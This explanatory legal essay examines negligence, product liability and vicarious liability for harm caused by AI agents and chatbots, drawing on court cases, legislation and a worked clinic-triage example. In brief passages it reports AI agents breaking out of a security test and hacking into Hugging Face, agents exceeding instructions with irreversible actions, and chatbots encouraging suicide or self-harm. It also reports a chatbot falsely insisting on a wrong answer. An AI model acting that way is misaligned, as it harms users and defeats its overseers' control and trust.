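Abbott points out that the law already holds people with below-average abilities to a standard they may be unable to meet. Judging people by the standard of a machine would put nearly everyone in that position. He would apply the rule only where the defendant could practically have used a machine. If the only safe self-driving car cost $1 million, an ordinary driver would not have to match it. People could also go on driving for pleasure, at their own risk. Machines would eventually be judged against other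 machines, so a court could compare a self-driving Audi's stopping distance with a self-driving Volvo's.

Abbott rejects the alternative of keeping the reasonable person standard and saying that a reasonable person would have let the car drive, because a machine may be better in general but worse in some conditions. He imagines a car that is ten times safer than a human overall but only half as safe on ice. A driver who skids on black ice should not be liable merely for choosing to drive, when the machine would probably have skidded too.

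Abbott expected it to be easier to establish what a computer would have done than what a person would have done. That is plausible for a vehicle's stopping distance but less so for a language model, which may rank the same message differently on different runs. A court might therefore have to test the model many times and decide how many failures are too many.

Ramakrishnan raises a more basic problem for any statistical comparison. If nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, a court that compares the model's error rate with the doctors' is comparing the model largely with itself, and the model will always pass. Diamantis's combined rate has the same weakness when one model dominates a field. Other systems have no obvious rivals. Ramakrishnan imagines a general household assistant that malfunctions and burns down the house, and he sees no sensible group of people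 or machines whose record could set the standard.

Examining only the model's conduct may overlook a careless developer. In another of his examples, a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat because its developer's database lists it as safe. The model may have been right to trust the database even if the developer was careless in supplying it, and the user's claim should not fail because the model behaved reasonably. This is a good reason not to let a reasonable-machine standard replace an inquiry into what the developer did.

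### Whether a tool can respond to reasons

The philosophical case against machine negligence accepts that the standard is objective but holds that it applies only to beings that can respond to reasons. The danger to his neighbour's cottages gave the farmer a reason to move his hayrick, and he was negligent because he could respond to that reason and did so badly. A tool cannot respond to reasons, so on this view its failure is only a malfunction. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz similarly explained responsibility for negligence by how an action relates to a person's powers of rational agency.

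The exception for very young children supports this argument, and so does the law's treatment of animals, since a victim sues a dog's owner, not the dog. The argument is also consistent with *Vaughan v Menlove*, where Tindal refused to adjust the standard to the farmer's intelligence but did not suggest that a defendant needed no intelligence at all.

It is unclear whether AI agents can respond to reasons. If a clinic tells its agent that a patient takes a blood-thinning drug, the agent may move the patient's message about a nosebleed up the list, as a nurse would. This could be described as responding to a reason, or as only processing words that usually go with urgent cases. Ramakrishnan thinks it sometimes makes sense to call a model negligent when it has weighed a risk badly. When a model produces an answer without any reasoning that people can follow, he thinks it may be incoherent to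 ask whether it was negligent.

If the objection is right, the agent cannot be blamed. A court could still compare the agent's output with what a careful nurse would have done, because that comparison does not require the agent to be capable of blame.

### The Vatican on moral agency

The Catholic Church took a position close to this objection in January 2025, when two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis had approved. It states that, between a machine and a human being, "only the latter is truly a moral agent", someone who makes free decisions and accepts their consequences. It places ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI on the human decision-makers and calls for people to be accountable at each stage.

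The note acknowledges that some systems learn by themselves and reach results in ways that people cannot reconstruct. It warns that human control may weaken as the systems become more capable, but says they still pursue goals that humans have given them. Pope Leo XIV made a similar point in a message to a conference on AI in Rome in June 2025. He repeated Francis's description of AI as above all a tool, and added that tools draw much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who use them.

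Both texts deal with moral responsibility and were not meant to settle lawsuits, whereas a patient's claim for damages depends on civil law. Innocent IV separated moral responsibility from civil liability when he denied that a monastery could commit a delict but still let its victims collect from it. One can likewise agree with the Vatican that the clinic's agent is not a moral agent and still think the clinic should pay for the agent's mistakes.

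### The responsibility gap

The Vatican's answer assumes that some human being is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had questioned this in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. When a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, he wrote, its maker or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

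Agents that create other agents make the problem worse. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent builds a team of smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave an innocent instruction, the developer made a general-purpose tool, and none of the software can be sued.

Lawyers have a partial answer to Matthias, because negligence law does not require anyone to predict the exact accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unforeseeable explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords still held the defendants liable, because burns of some kind were foreseeable. Similarly, the clinic cannot know which message its agent will misread, but at a rate of 1 in 2,000 it can expect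 about one misreading a year.

Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), argues that robots often work with people who supervise the work and can stop it, so those people are responsible. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. John Danaher, by contrast, expects in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people will go on looking for someone to punish after a robot causes harm, even when nobody deserves it.

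Danaher's worry about blame may well be justified. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* defines the gap more broadly, as a mismatch between how people attribute responsibility and how they think they should. Even if a rule makes the clinic pay, the mismatch could remain, because the patient may still feel that nobody has answered for what happened.

The argument for a liability gap is strongest when a system causes a kind of harm that no reasonable developer would have expected. Such cases should become rarer as developers gain experience. For example, a developer who was surprised when its agents broke out of a security test could not plausibly claim to be surprised if it happened again.

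### Careless output and the choice of defendant

A court can judge an output careless without making the system a defendant. Abbott would compare the computer's act with a reasonable person's, but he notes that computers own nothing, and he would have the manufacturer and others in the supply chain pay the damages. Mukherjee and Chang would treat how an AI system pursued its goal, what it predicted, and what safety features it had as evidence about the people who developed, operated or used it. Goal-seeking behaviour, for example, would stand in for intention and help a court trace fault to one of them.

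Naming an object in a lawsuit does not make it responsible either. The casks are the defendant in *United States v 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), but such cases settle who may keep the property. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* explains that these cases give the court power over people who are absent or unknown, and attribute nothing to the wine.

Recent work mostly agrees that a human being or an organisation has to answer in the end. Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) presents a paper that rejects both legal personality for AI and the idea that AI systems are "mere tools". The paper proposes rules ranging from ordinary fault to strict liability and even prohibition, depending on how transparent, supervised and predictable a system is. A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*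 (2026), observes that companies, and even Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. Making an AI agent a defendant would not provide such a person.

For the patient whose message the agent misread, a finding that the output was careless is therefore enough only if a rule makes the clinic or the developer liable for it, and courts have not generally adopted such a rule for software. Without one, the patient has to show that a person or company was careless. CALI's chapter on breach advises students to look for a precaution that the defendant could have taken but did not. In the clinic case that might be human review, and whether a reasonable clinic would have spent $60,000 on it depends on how that cost compares with the risk.

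## When the developer answers: negligence and defective products

The patient whose message the agent misread may prefer to sue the developer, which probably has more money than the clinic and knows more about how the agent fails. But a developer does not owe compensation just because its agent made a mistake. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, so the patient has to show that the company itself was careless. Where the law treats software as a product, she can instead argue that the agent was defective.

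### What a careful developer does

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI breached its duty to design a safe product, tested ChatGPT inadequately and failed to warn of its risks. In a separate count for gross negligence, the state alleges that the company ignored precautions its own scientists had voiced, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. Florida also sued Altman personally, much as claimants in medieval England named an abbot along with his monk, although in this case the company has most of the money.

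A developer is negligent only if it could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, though it need not have foreseen the exact accident, as the case of the Edinburgh manhole showed. Medical harm from a chatbot easily meets this test, because no developer of a general-purpose chatbot could plausibly claim that it never imagined people asking about their medicines. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive.

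Liability is harder to decide when a user commits a crime. After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The common law does not usually hold people responsible for a stranger's crime, but it makes exceptions for some relationships. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held in *Tarasoff* that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A developer whose software processes every message resembles a therapist in some ways and a telephone company in others, and its liability may depend on what its monitoring had detected.

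For agents that carry out tasks, *Acting with AI* (2026) includes control, authorization, reliance and deviation from the assigned task among the factors a court should consider. A developer can more easily argue that it did not foresee a harm if the agent had deviated far from its task, but that defence is weaker if ordinary testing would have revealed such deviation.

A developer cannot plead ignorance of what a reasonable test would have revealed, any more than a defendant could under *Si culpa tua*. If the clinic's patients often misspell drug names, a reasonable developer would test the agent on misspelled messages before selling it to clinics.

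Once the developer knows about a weakness, it can fix it or warn people about it. The clinic cannot do much with a notice that "AI can make mistakes"; it needs to know that misspelled drug names are the problem. AI is often easier to fix than older products. A carmaker has to persuade thousands of owners to visit a garage, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once. It cannot do that once it has published a model's files for anyone to download, which is a reason to test such a model more thoroughly before release.

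The patient must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. A physical injury, such as heart damage after a delay in treatment, qualifies. But negligence law protects people from purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that talks to a child in a highly sexualised way and causes severe distress. He thinks that without a change in the law, the child would have no negligence claim, even if the developer was careless and could have foreseen the distress.

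A 2025 California statute bars defendants from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### The Hand test in the clinic case

Reasonable care does not mean every possible precaution. The best-known way of drawing the line comes from Learned Hand, an American federal judge, in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge loaded with flour had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk. Its bargee, the man in charge of it, had been away for 21 hours, and if he had been aboard he could have called for help in time. Hand asked whether the owner should have kept someone on board, and reduced the question to three quantities: the burden of the precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident without it (*P*) and the loss if the accident happened (*L*). The owner was careless if

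*B* < *P* × *L*.

The court found that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours.

The clinic's agent misreads one urgent message a year, and one misreading in four causes a loss of $400,000. The expected loss is 1/4 × $400,000 = $100,000 a year. Human review would cost $60,000. If review would catch every misreading, it costs less than the loss it prevents, and a clinic that skips it is careless under the Hand test.

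The reason is that economists want safety policy to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. Tom Lenard of the Technology Policy Institute described the goal this way when he interviewed Abraham in *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*. The combined cost here is $100,000 without review and $60,000 with it.

The result depends on what share of the misreadings the reviewers would catch. If they would catch only half, review would save $50,000 and cost $60,000, and the clinic could reasonably do without it. Review would break even if they caught 60 per cent.

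Whether a precaution is worthwhile also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the agent can flag its low-confidence readings, and a nurse could check just those messages for $12,000 a year and catch 70 per cent of the misreadings. That would save $70,000. Checking all the other messages would cost another $48,000 and save at most another $30,000, so the full review is no longer worthwhile. Hand's formula works properly only if a court applies it to each additional step of care, because a precaution can be worthwhile compared with doing nothing but not compared with a better alternative.

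Judges and juries rarely do calculations like these. Judges usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and nobody in a real case knows *P* to the nearest thousandth. The test is also open to a moral objection, because it treats a dollar of the clinic's budget and a dollar of the patient's loss as equal even though the clinic saves the money and the patient has the heart attack. Still, a court applying the formula has to ask about a particular precaution, its cost and its likely effect, and a claimant who says only that the company should have been more careful hasn't answered those questions.

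### What the developer could have done about the misreadings

Hiring reviewers was the clinic's decision, and how a court would divide fault between the two companies is a question for the next section. The developer's own precautions look different because it sells the same agent to many clinics. If it has 100 customers like this one, misreadings cause an expected loss of $10 million a year. With invented costs, and taking each precaution by itself:

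| Precaution by the developer | Yearly cost | Misreadings prevented | Expected loss avoided | Required by the Hand test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on misspelled messages and retrain | $1 million | 30% | $3 million | Yes |
| Send doubtful messages to a nurse automatically | $1.3 million | 70% | $7 million | Yes |
| Keep the agent off the market until it misreads half as many | $8 million | 50% | $5 million | No |

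The testing costs ten times one clinic's expected loss, so no clinic would pay for it alone. The developer is still responsible for doing it, because the developer can spread the cost over everyone who benefits. A large developer should therefore take precautions that no single customer could justify paying for.

If the agent were kept off the market, the main loss would fall on patients, who would wait longer for an answer. Ramakrishnan thinks an advantage of negligence is that courts can consider how a system benefits people other than its developer. He fears that developers would withhold useful systems under stricter rules, which make them pay for harm but do not reward them for benefits they cannot charge for.

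The precautions also affect one another. Once the developer has arranged for nurses to see the doubtful messages, the remaining expected loss is $3 million. If testing and retraining would prevent 30 per cent of that, they would save $900,000, which is less than they cost. So a developer could reasonably skip the testing if it had actually set up the nurse review. Without that, it would need some reason to believe that clinics hired their own reviewers, and could not assume that they probably would.

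### Defective products and the case of Sewell Setzer

A product can be defective because the maker designed it badly or because it came without adequate instructions or warnings. American courts use two main tests for a bad design. Under one, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, the claimant describes a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, which usually requires something like Hand's comparison of costs and risks.

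The patient could satisfy either test if the agent had marked "crushing chest pain since last night" as routine. People expect a medical triage system to recognise that message as urgent, and a version that sent doubtful messages to a nurse is an obvious alternative design. If the message had been so garbled that it would have baffled a nurse, the patient would need the second test, because people would not expect the system to understand it.

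This helps her only if software counts as a product. Courts developed product liability for things like bottles and cars, and they have usually judged services by ordinary negligence. Ramakrishnan reports that no American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

A federal case came closest to an answer. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who took his own life, had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the platform, and Google. She alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself.

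In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead, including wrongful death, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports. The companies had argued that product liability could not apply to a service. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than ideas the chatbot expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) places her refusal to dismiss the design claim in a line of decisions, beginning with social media platforms, in which courts look at how a system works rather than what its owner calls it.

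That distinction is reasonable but will be hard to apply. The lack of an age check is a feature of the app. A sentence encouraging a boy to kill himself is expression, but the model's design produced it, and the sentence caused the harm. Defendants have a strong incentive to describe everything as speech. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, for example, a widow has had to argue that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

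No jury heard Garcia's case. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle it and several similar ones, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability in the court filings. The court then dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). One federal trial judge thought a chatbot app could be a product, but the case did not establish that this one was defective or that it caused the death of Garcia's son, and state courts do not have to follow the judge's view.

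Even if every state accepted that software is a product, some victims would still need to sue for negligence. Product liability generally covers things a company has sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan points out that a model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally, or after someone has stolen it. For example, OpenAI had not sold Hugging Face the agents that hacked into it. A negligence claim would not fail for that reason, because it concerns how carefully OpenAI ran its security test.

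### A false answer in Hangzhou

In December 2025, a Chinese court took the opposite view from Judge Conway. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes how a Mr Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, told him he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

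The court first held that the chatbot had not made a binding promise. An AI system has no legal personality under Chinese law, so it could not make a promise of its own, and the court found no evidence that the company had meant to make one through it. Mr Liang also could not reasonably rely on the chatbot's words as the company's commitment.

The judges then held that generative AI is a service, not a product. They reasoned that it has no stable, standard quality that anyone could inspect, and that strict product liability would overburden providers and hold back innovation. The claimant therefore had to show fault. The company had put clear notices on its welcome page and in the app, completed the required national security filings and used the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. The court found no fault and no actual harm. Neither side appealed, so the decision is final.

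Mr Liang's claim was weak under almost any rule, because the false answer had done him very little harm. The reasoning would matter more to the clinic's patient. The court said that providers whose services extend to healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical standards, so the notices that protected a general chatbot might not protect the developer of a triage agent. But the argument about quality is an odd reason for leniency, because if nobody can inspect a system's quality, its buyers are less able to protect themselves and its maker has more to explain.

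### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union has settled by legislation whether software is a product, a question American courts are still deciding. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. Its recital 13 adds that the developer of software, including an AI system, counts as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. A company that supplies a defective model as a component of someone else's product is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Liability does not depend on fault, so the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless.

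A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people could foreseeably use it, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability simply by showing that its agent learned the harmful behaviour after release. A product does not become defective merely because a better one is released later. On this point, the clinic's supplier is better off than it would be under Diamantis's combined rate.

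The rules cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. They do not cover purely financial loss, and only human beings can claim. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied commercially. The recitals also exclude pure information, such as the contents of an e-book, so European courts may have to draw a distinction like Judge Conway's when a chatbot's wrong answer injures someone.

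A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the software was still within its control and the defect was caused by an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. In effect, the manufacturer has a duty to keep fixing the product. A second, more generous defence applies if the manufacturer proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant, but the defence may succeed for a new kind of AI failure. Member states may withdraw this second defence for particular categories of products.

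The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, but a correction published in May 2026 changed it, apparently to close a one-day gap, since the 1985 directive covers only products sold before the 9th. An agent sold to a clinic in October 2026 remains under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. The new directive works through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026, so a patient in Lyon would need to check the French law and when it took effect.

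The European Commission had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Its 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Each country's own rules of proof therefore still govern ordinary negligence claims. This matters most to people the product rules don't cover, such as a customer who loses money because of an AI agent's misleading output but isn't injured.

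### The AI LEAD Act

Two US senators, the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, have proposed a federal answer. Under the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, every AI system would be a product, and a claimant could sue the developer on any of four grounds:

- The developer failed to take reasonable care in the design.
- It failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise about it.
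- The system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

A claimant alleging careless design would have to show a reasonable alternative, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill defines "design" to include the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that a behaviour was outside the design merely because nobody intended it.

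The bill also covers more kinds of harm than negligence law or the European directive, including financial and reputational injury and serious emotional distress, so the child in Ramakrishnan's example would have a claim. Developers could not use their terms and conditions to limit liability unreasonably. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg objects that the bill would raise questions of fairness by applying to harm that happened before it became law. This objection is reasonable for the provisions based on new duties, but weaker where the developer already had a duty to take care.

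Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still in committee.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

States have begun suing AI companies without waiting for Congress. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies in early 2026 was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, claiming negligence, strict liability for a defective design, and violations of the state's deceptive trade practices law.

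On 14 October 2026 eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states are suing under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that AI policies should apply to the whole industry, not to one company. The states still have to prove their allegations.

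The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That restriction is very different from compensating an injured person, and a state judge would have to decide whether the models are aligned, which specialists have not worked out how to measure.

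Consumer protection claims have a practical advantage, however. If a state alleges that a company called its chatbot safe while knowing that it was not, the important evidence is in advertisements and internal emails, and nobody has to explain how the model works. Florida, for instance, cites posts in its complaint in which OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for managing health, and objects that the company's advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT could be wrong.

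### Proving a fault inside an opaque model

An injured patient does not have that shortcut. She has to connect one misreading to something the developer did, but the model consists of billions of numbers that even its makers cannot read as instructions. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, report that some scholars have found this "black-box" problem insurmountable. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) asks how anyone could prove such a model defective in a product liability case, though it calls strict liability for every AI harm a siren song.

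The objection is partly right, but a claimant seldom needs to know which numbers produced the mistake, just as courts have never needed to inspect employees' brains to judge them. She can show that the developer was careless from the record of what its staff did. If they never tried the agent on misspelled messages, they skipped a reasonable test, even if nobody can explain how the agent read hers.

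Causation is harder to prove. Suppose the clinic's patients were harmed after the developer carelessly omitted testing that would have prevented 30 per cent of the misreadings. Each patient must prove that, more likely than not, the testing would have prevented hers. On the averages alone, there is a 70 per cent chance that the agent would have misread her message anyway, so she loses. Every other patient loses for the same reason, and the developer pays nothing, although its carelessness caused 30 per cent of the injuries.

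Causation can be tested by experiment when the harm comes from software. An expert can send the patient's message several hundred times to the model as the developer sold it, and then to a version that has had the missing training. No such test is possible with a human defendant, such as a nurse who might not have made a mistake after an extra hour of sleep. If the old version of the model usually fails and the new one almost never does, the patient has good evidence that the lack of training caused her harm. This works only if the developer has kept the old version and the records of what it received, and lets her use them.

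Disclosure duties are meant to give her that access. Under the European Union's directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the court can require the company to present the material in an understandable form. American litigants already have broad rights to obtain documents from the other side before trial. Wu (2026) argues in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* that transparency duties combined with disclosure of evidence can lighten the victim's burden even under a fault rule.

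If disclosure is not enough, the law can presume what the claimant cannot prove. The directive has several presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind typically follows from it.
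- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

A patient whose chest pain the agent marked as routine could rely on the obvious malfunction to establish a defect and on its typical consequence, delayed treatment, to establish causation. She might never need an expert to examine the model. The AI LEAD Act would similarly allow a court to infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause.

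Ramakrishnan wants negligence law to do something similar. It already has a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse window onto a man in the street, and he did not have to explain how, because barrels do not usually fall from windows unless someone is careless. Ramakrishnan would let a jury find a developer careless solely because its model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. In a stronger version, the developer would then have to prove that it had been careful. He expects victims to find evidence of negligence in most cases anyway, so the main benefit would be that they could find a lawyer and negotiate a settlement without first paying for a long search.

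The barrel is a poor comparison for some AI mistakes. Even a carefully built agent will occasionally misread a message, so a single misreading, unlike a falling barrel, is weak evidence that the developer was negligent. Presuming negligence is fair when the agent misreads the plain message about chest pain, which a well-tested agent should almost never get wrong. If courts extended the presumption to the garbled message, the developer would have to pay for mistakes that reasonable care would not have prevented, which is in effect strict liability.

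According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that AI will be no harder for English courts than earlier technologies were, and that judges can extend the existing rules by analogy. That may be true of the legal principles, but a patient who cannot afford an expert may still struggle to prove a claim.

Disclosure also has a perverse effect, which Ramakrishnan considers one of the most serious weaknesses of liability as a way to govern AI. A developer that investigates a danger thoroughly creates records that a claimant can later use against it in court, and it can avoid creating them by not investigating. A court can treat the failure to investigate as negligence only if the claimant can name the test that the company should have run, which she cannot do for a risk that nobody outside the company has thought of. He concludes that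 government bodies or neutral outside experts need the power to make sure that developers investigate these risks before anyone is hurt.

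## When the operator or user answers: supervision, agency and shared fault

The patient whose message the agent misread may find it simpler to sue the clinic than the developer. The clinic chose the agent, gave it her message and decided whether a nurse would check its work. The clinic could argue that the agent acted on its own, but that defence is recent and has not succeeded so far.

### Air Canada's chatbot

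In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. That was wrong, and a page the chatbot linked to gave the correct policy. The airline refused a refund, so Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

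In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

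The case is famous for the phrase "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which was Rivers's paraphrase of Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes the words to the airline itself. According to the law firm Lerners, the airline had argued that it was not liable for misinformation from any agent, servant or representative, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity. The airline's actual argument was, if anything, weaker than the paraphrase, because courts have held companies liable for their human representatives' statements since *Barwick*.

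Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of the law, which had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough. An operator that could show thorough testing might do better, much as the chatbot company did in Hangzhou.

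### California's ban on the defence

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it autonomously caused the alleged harm. In *AB 316* (2025), the Office of Senate Floor Analyses found no example of a defendant using this defence successfully, and described the bill as ruling out "this avenue of deflecting blame" in advance.

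Two business groups had objected that the bill might keep out relevant evidence. The final text still lets a defendant argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. The statute therefore restricts defendants less than it seems to. The clinic cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided by itself to mark the message as routine. But that defence was attractive mainly because it implied that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, and the clinic can still argue that directly.

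Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, think the argument from surprise should usually fail too, because agents in published incidents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions. They are surely right about a misread message, since the clinic should expect about one a year. The argument from surprise is stronger if the agent does something far outside its task, such as writing to a patient's employer, and no comparable agent has done anything like it before.

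AB 316 also creates no new liability. A patient in California still has to prove that the clinic was careless, or rely on another rule that makes the clinic liable.

### Google's summaries in Munich

A German court went further and treated the words of Google's AI system as Google's own. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", a combination Google's autocomplete had suggested. Above the usual links, an AI-written overview answered "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It associated the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

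In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May and widely reported in June, a Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and a related company. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It had relied on earlier rulings under which a search engine answers for other people's pages only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. The judges gave three main reasons for refusing it that protection:

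- The overview answered the question in its own words and arranged the answer in its own way.
- It made statements that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- The owners of those pages had not made the statements, so the publishers would otherwise have had no adequate remedy.

Google also argued that people know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if readers could have disproved it with more research. They added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check it.

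In effect, the point about remedies answers the responsibility gap. Even if no human being wrote the statement, the court assigned it to the company that controlled the algorithms. But the order was an interim injunction, and a German claimant can get an injunction without proving fault. Damages normally require intention or negligence, so the publishers would have had more to prove if they had sought them. Google said it would appeal, as Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

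In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) places the ruling beside decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and sees German courts converging, but their decisions are less uniform than that. The Frankfurt court accepted liability for AI overviews in principle but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges thought users understand a summary as drawn from other people's websites. Both results may be correct, since the claims were of different kinds, but the Munich and Berlin courts disagree about whose words the summaries are. Germany's Federal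 Court of Justice may have to decide, because the Hamm court allowed an appeal to it.

### Why vicarious liability does not reach the agent

The clinic is vicariously liable if a nurse it employs carelessly misreads a message, however well it trained her. A court cannot apply this rule when the agent misreads the same message, because vicarious liability requires an underlying tort and the system cannot commit one.

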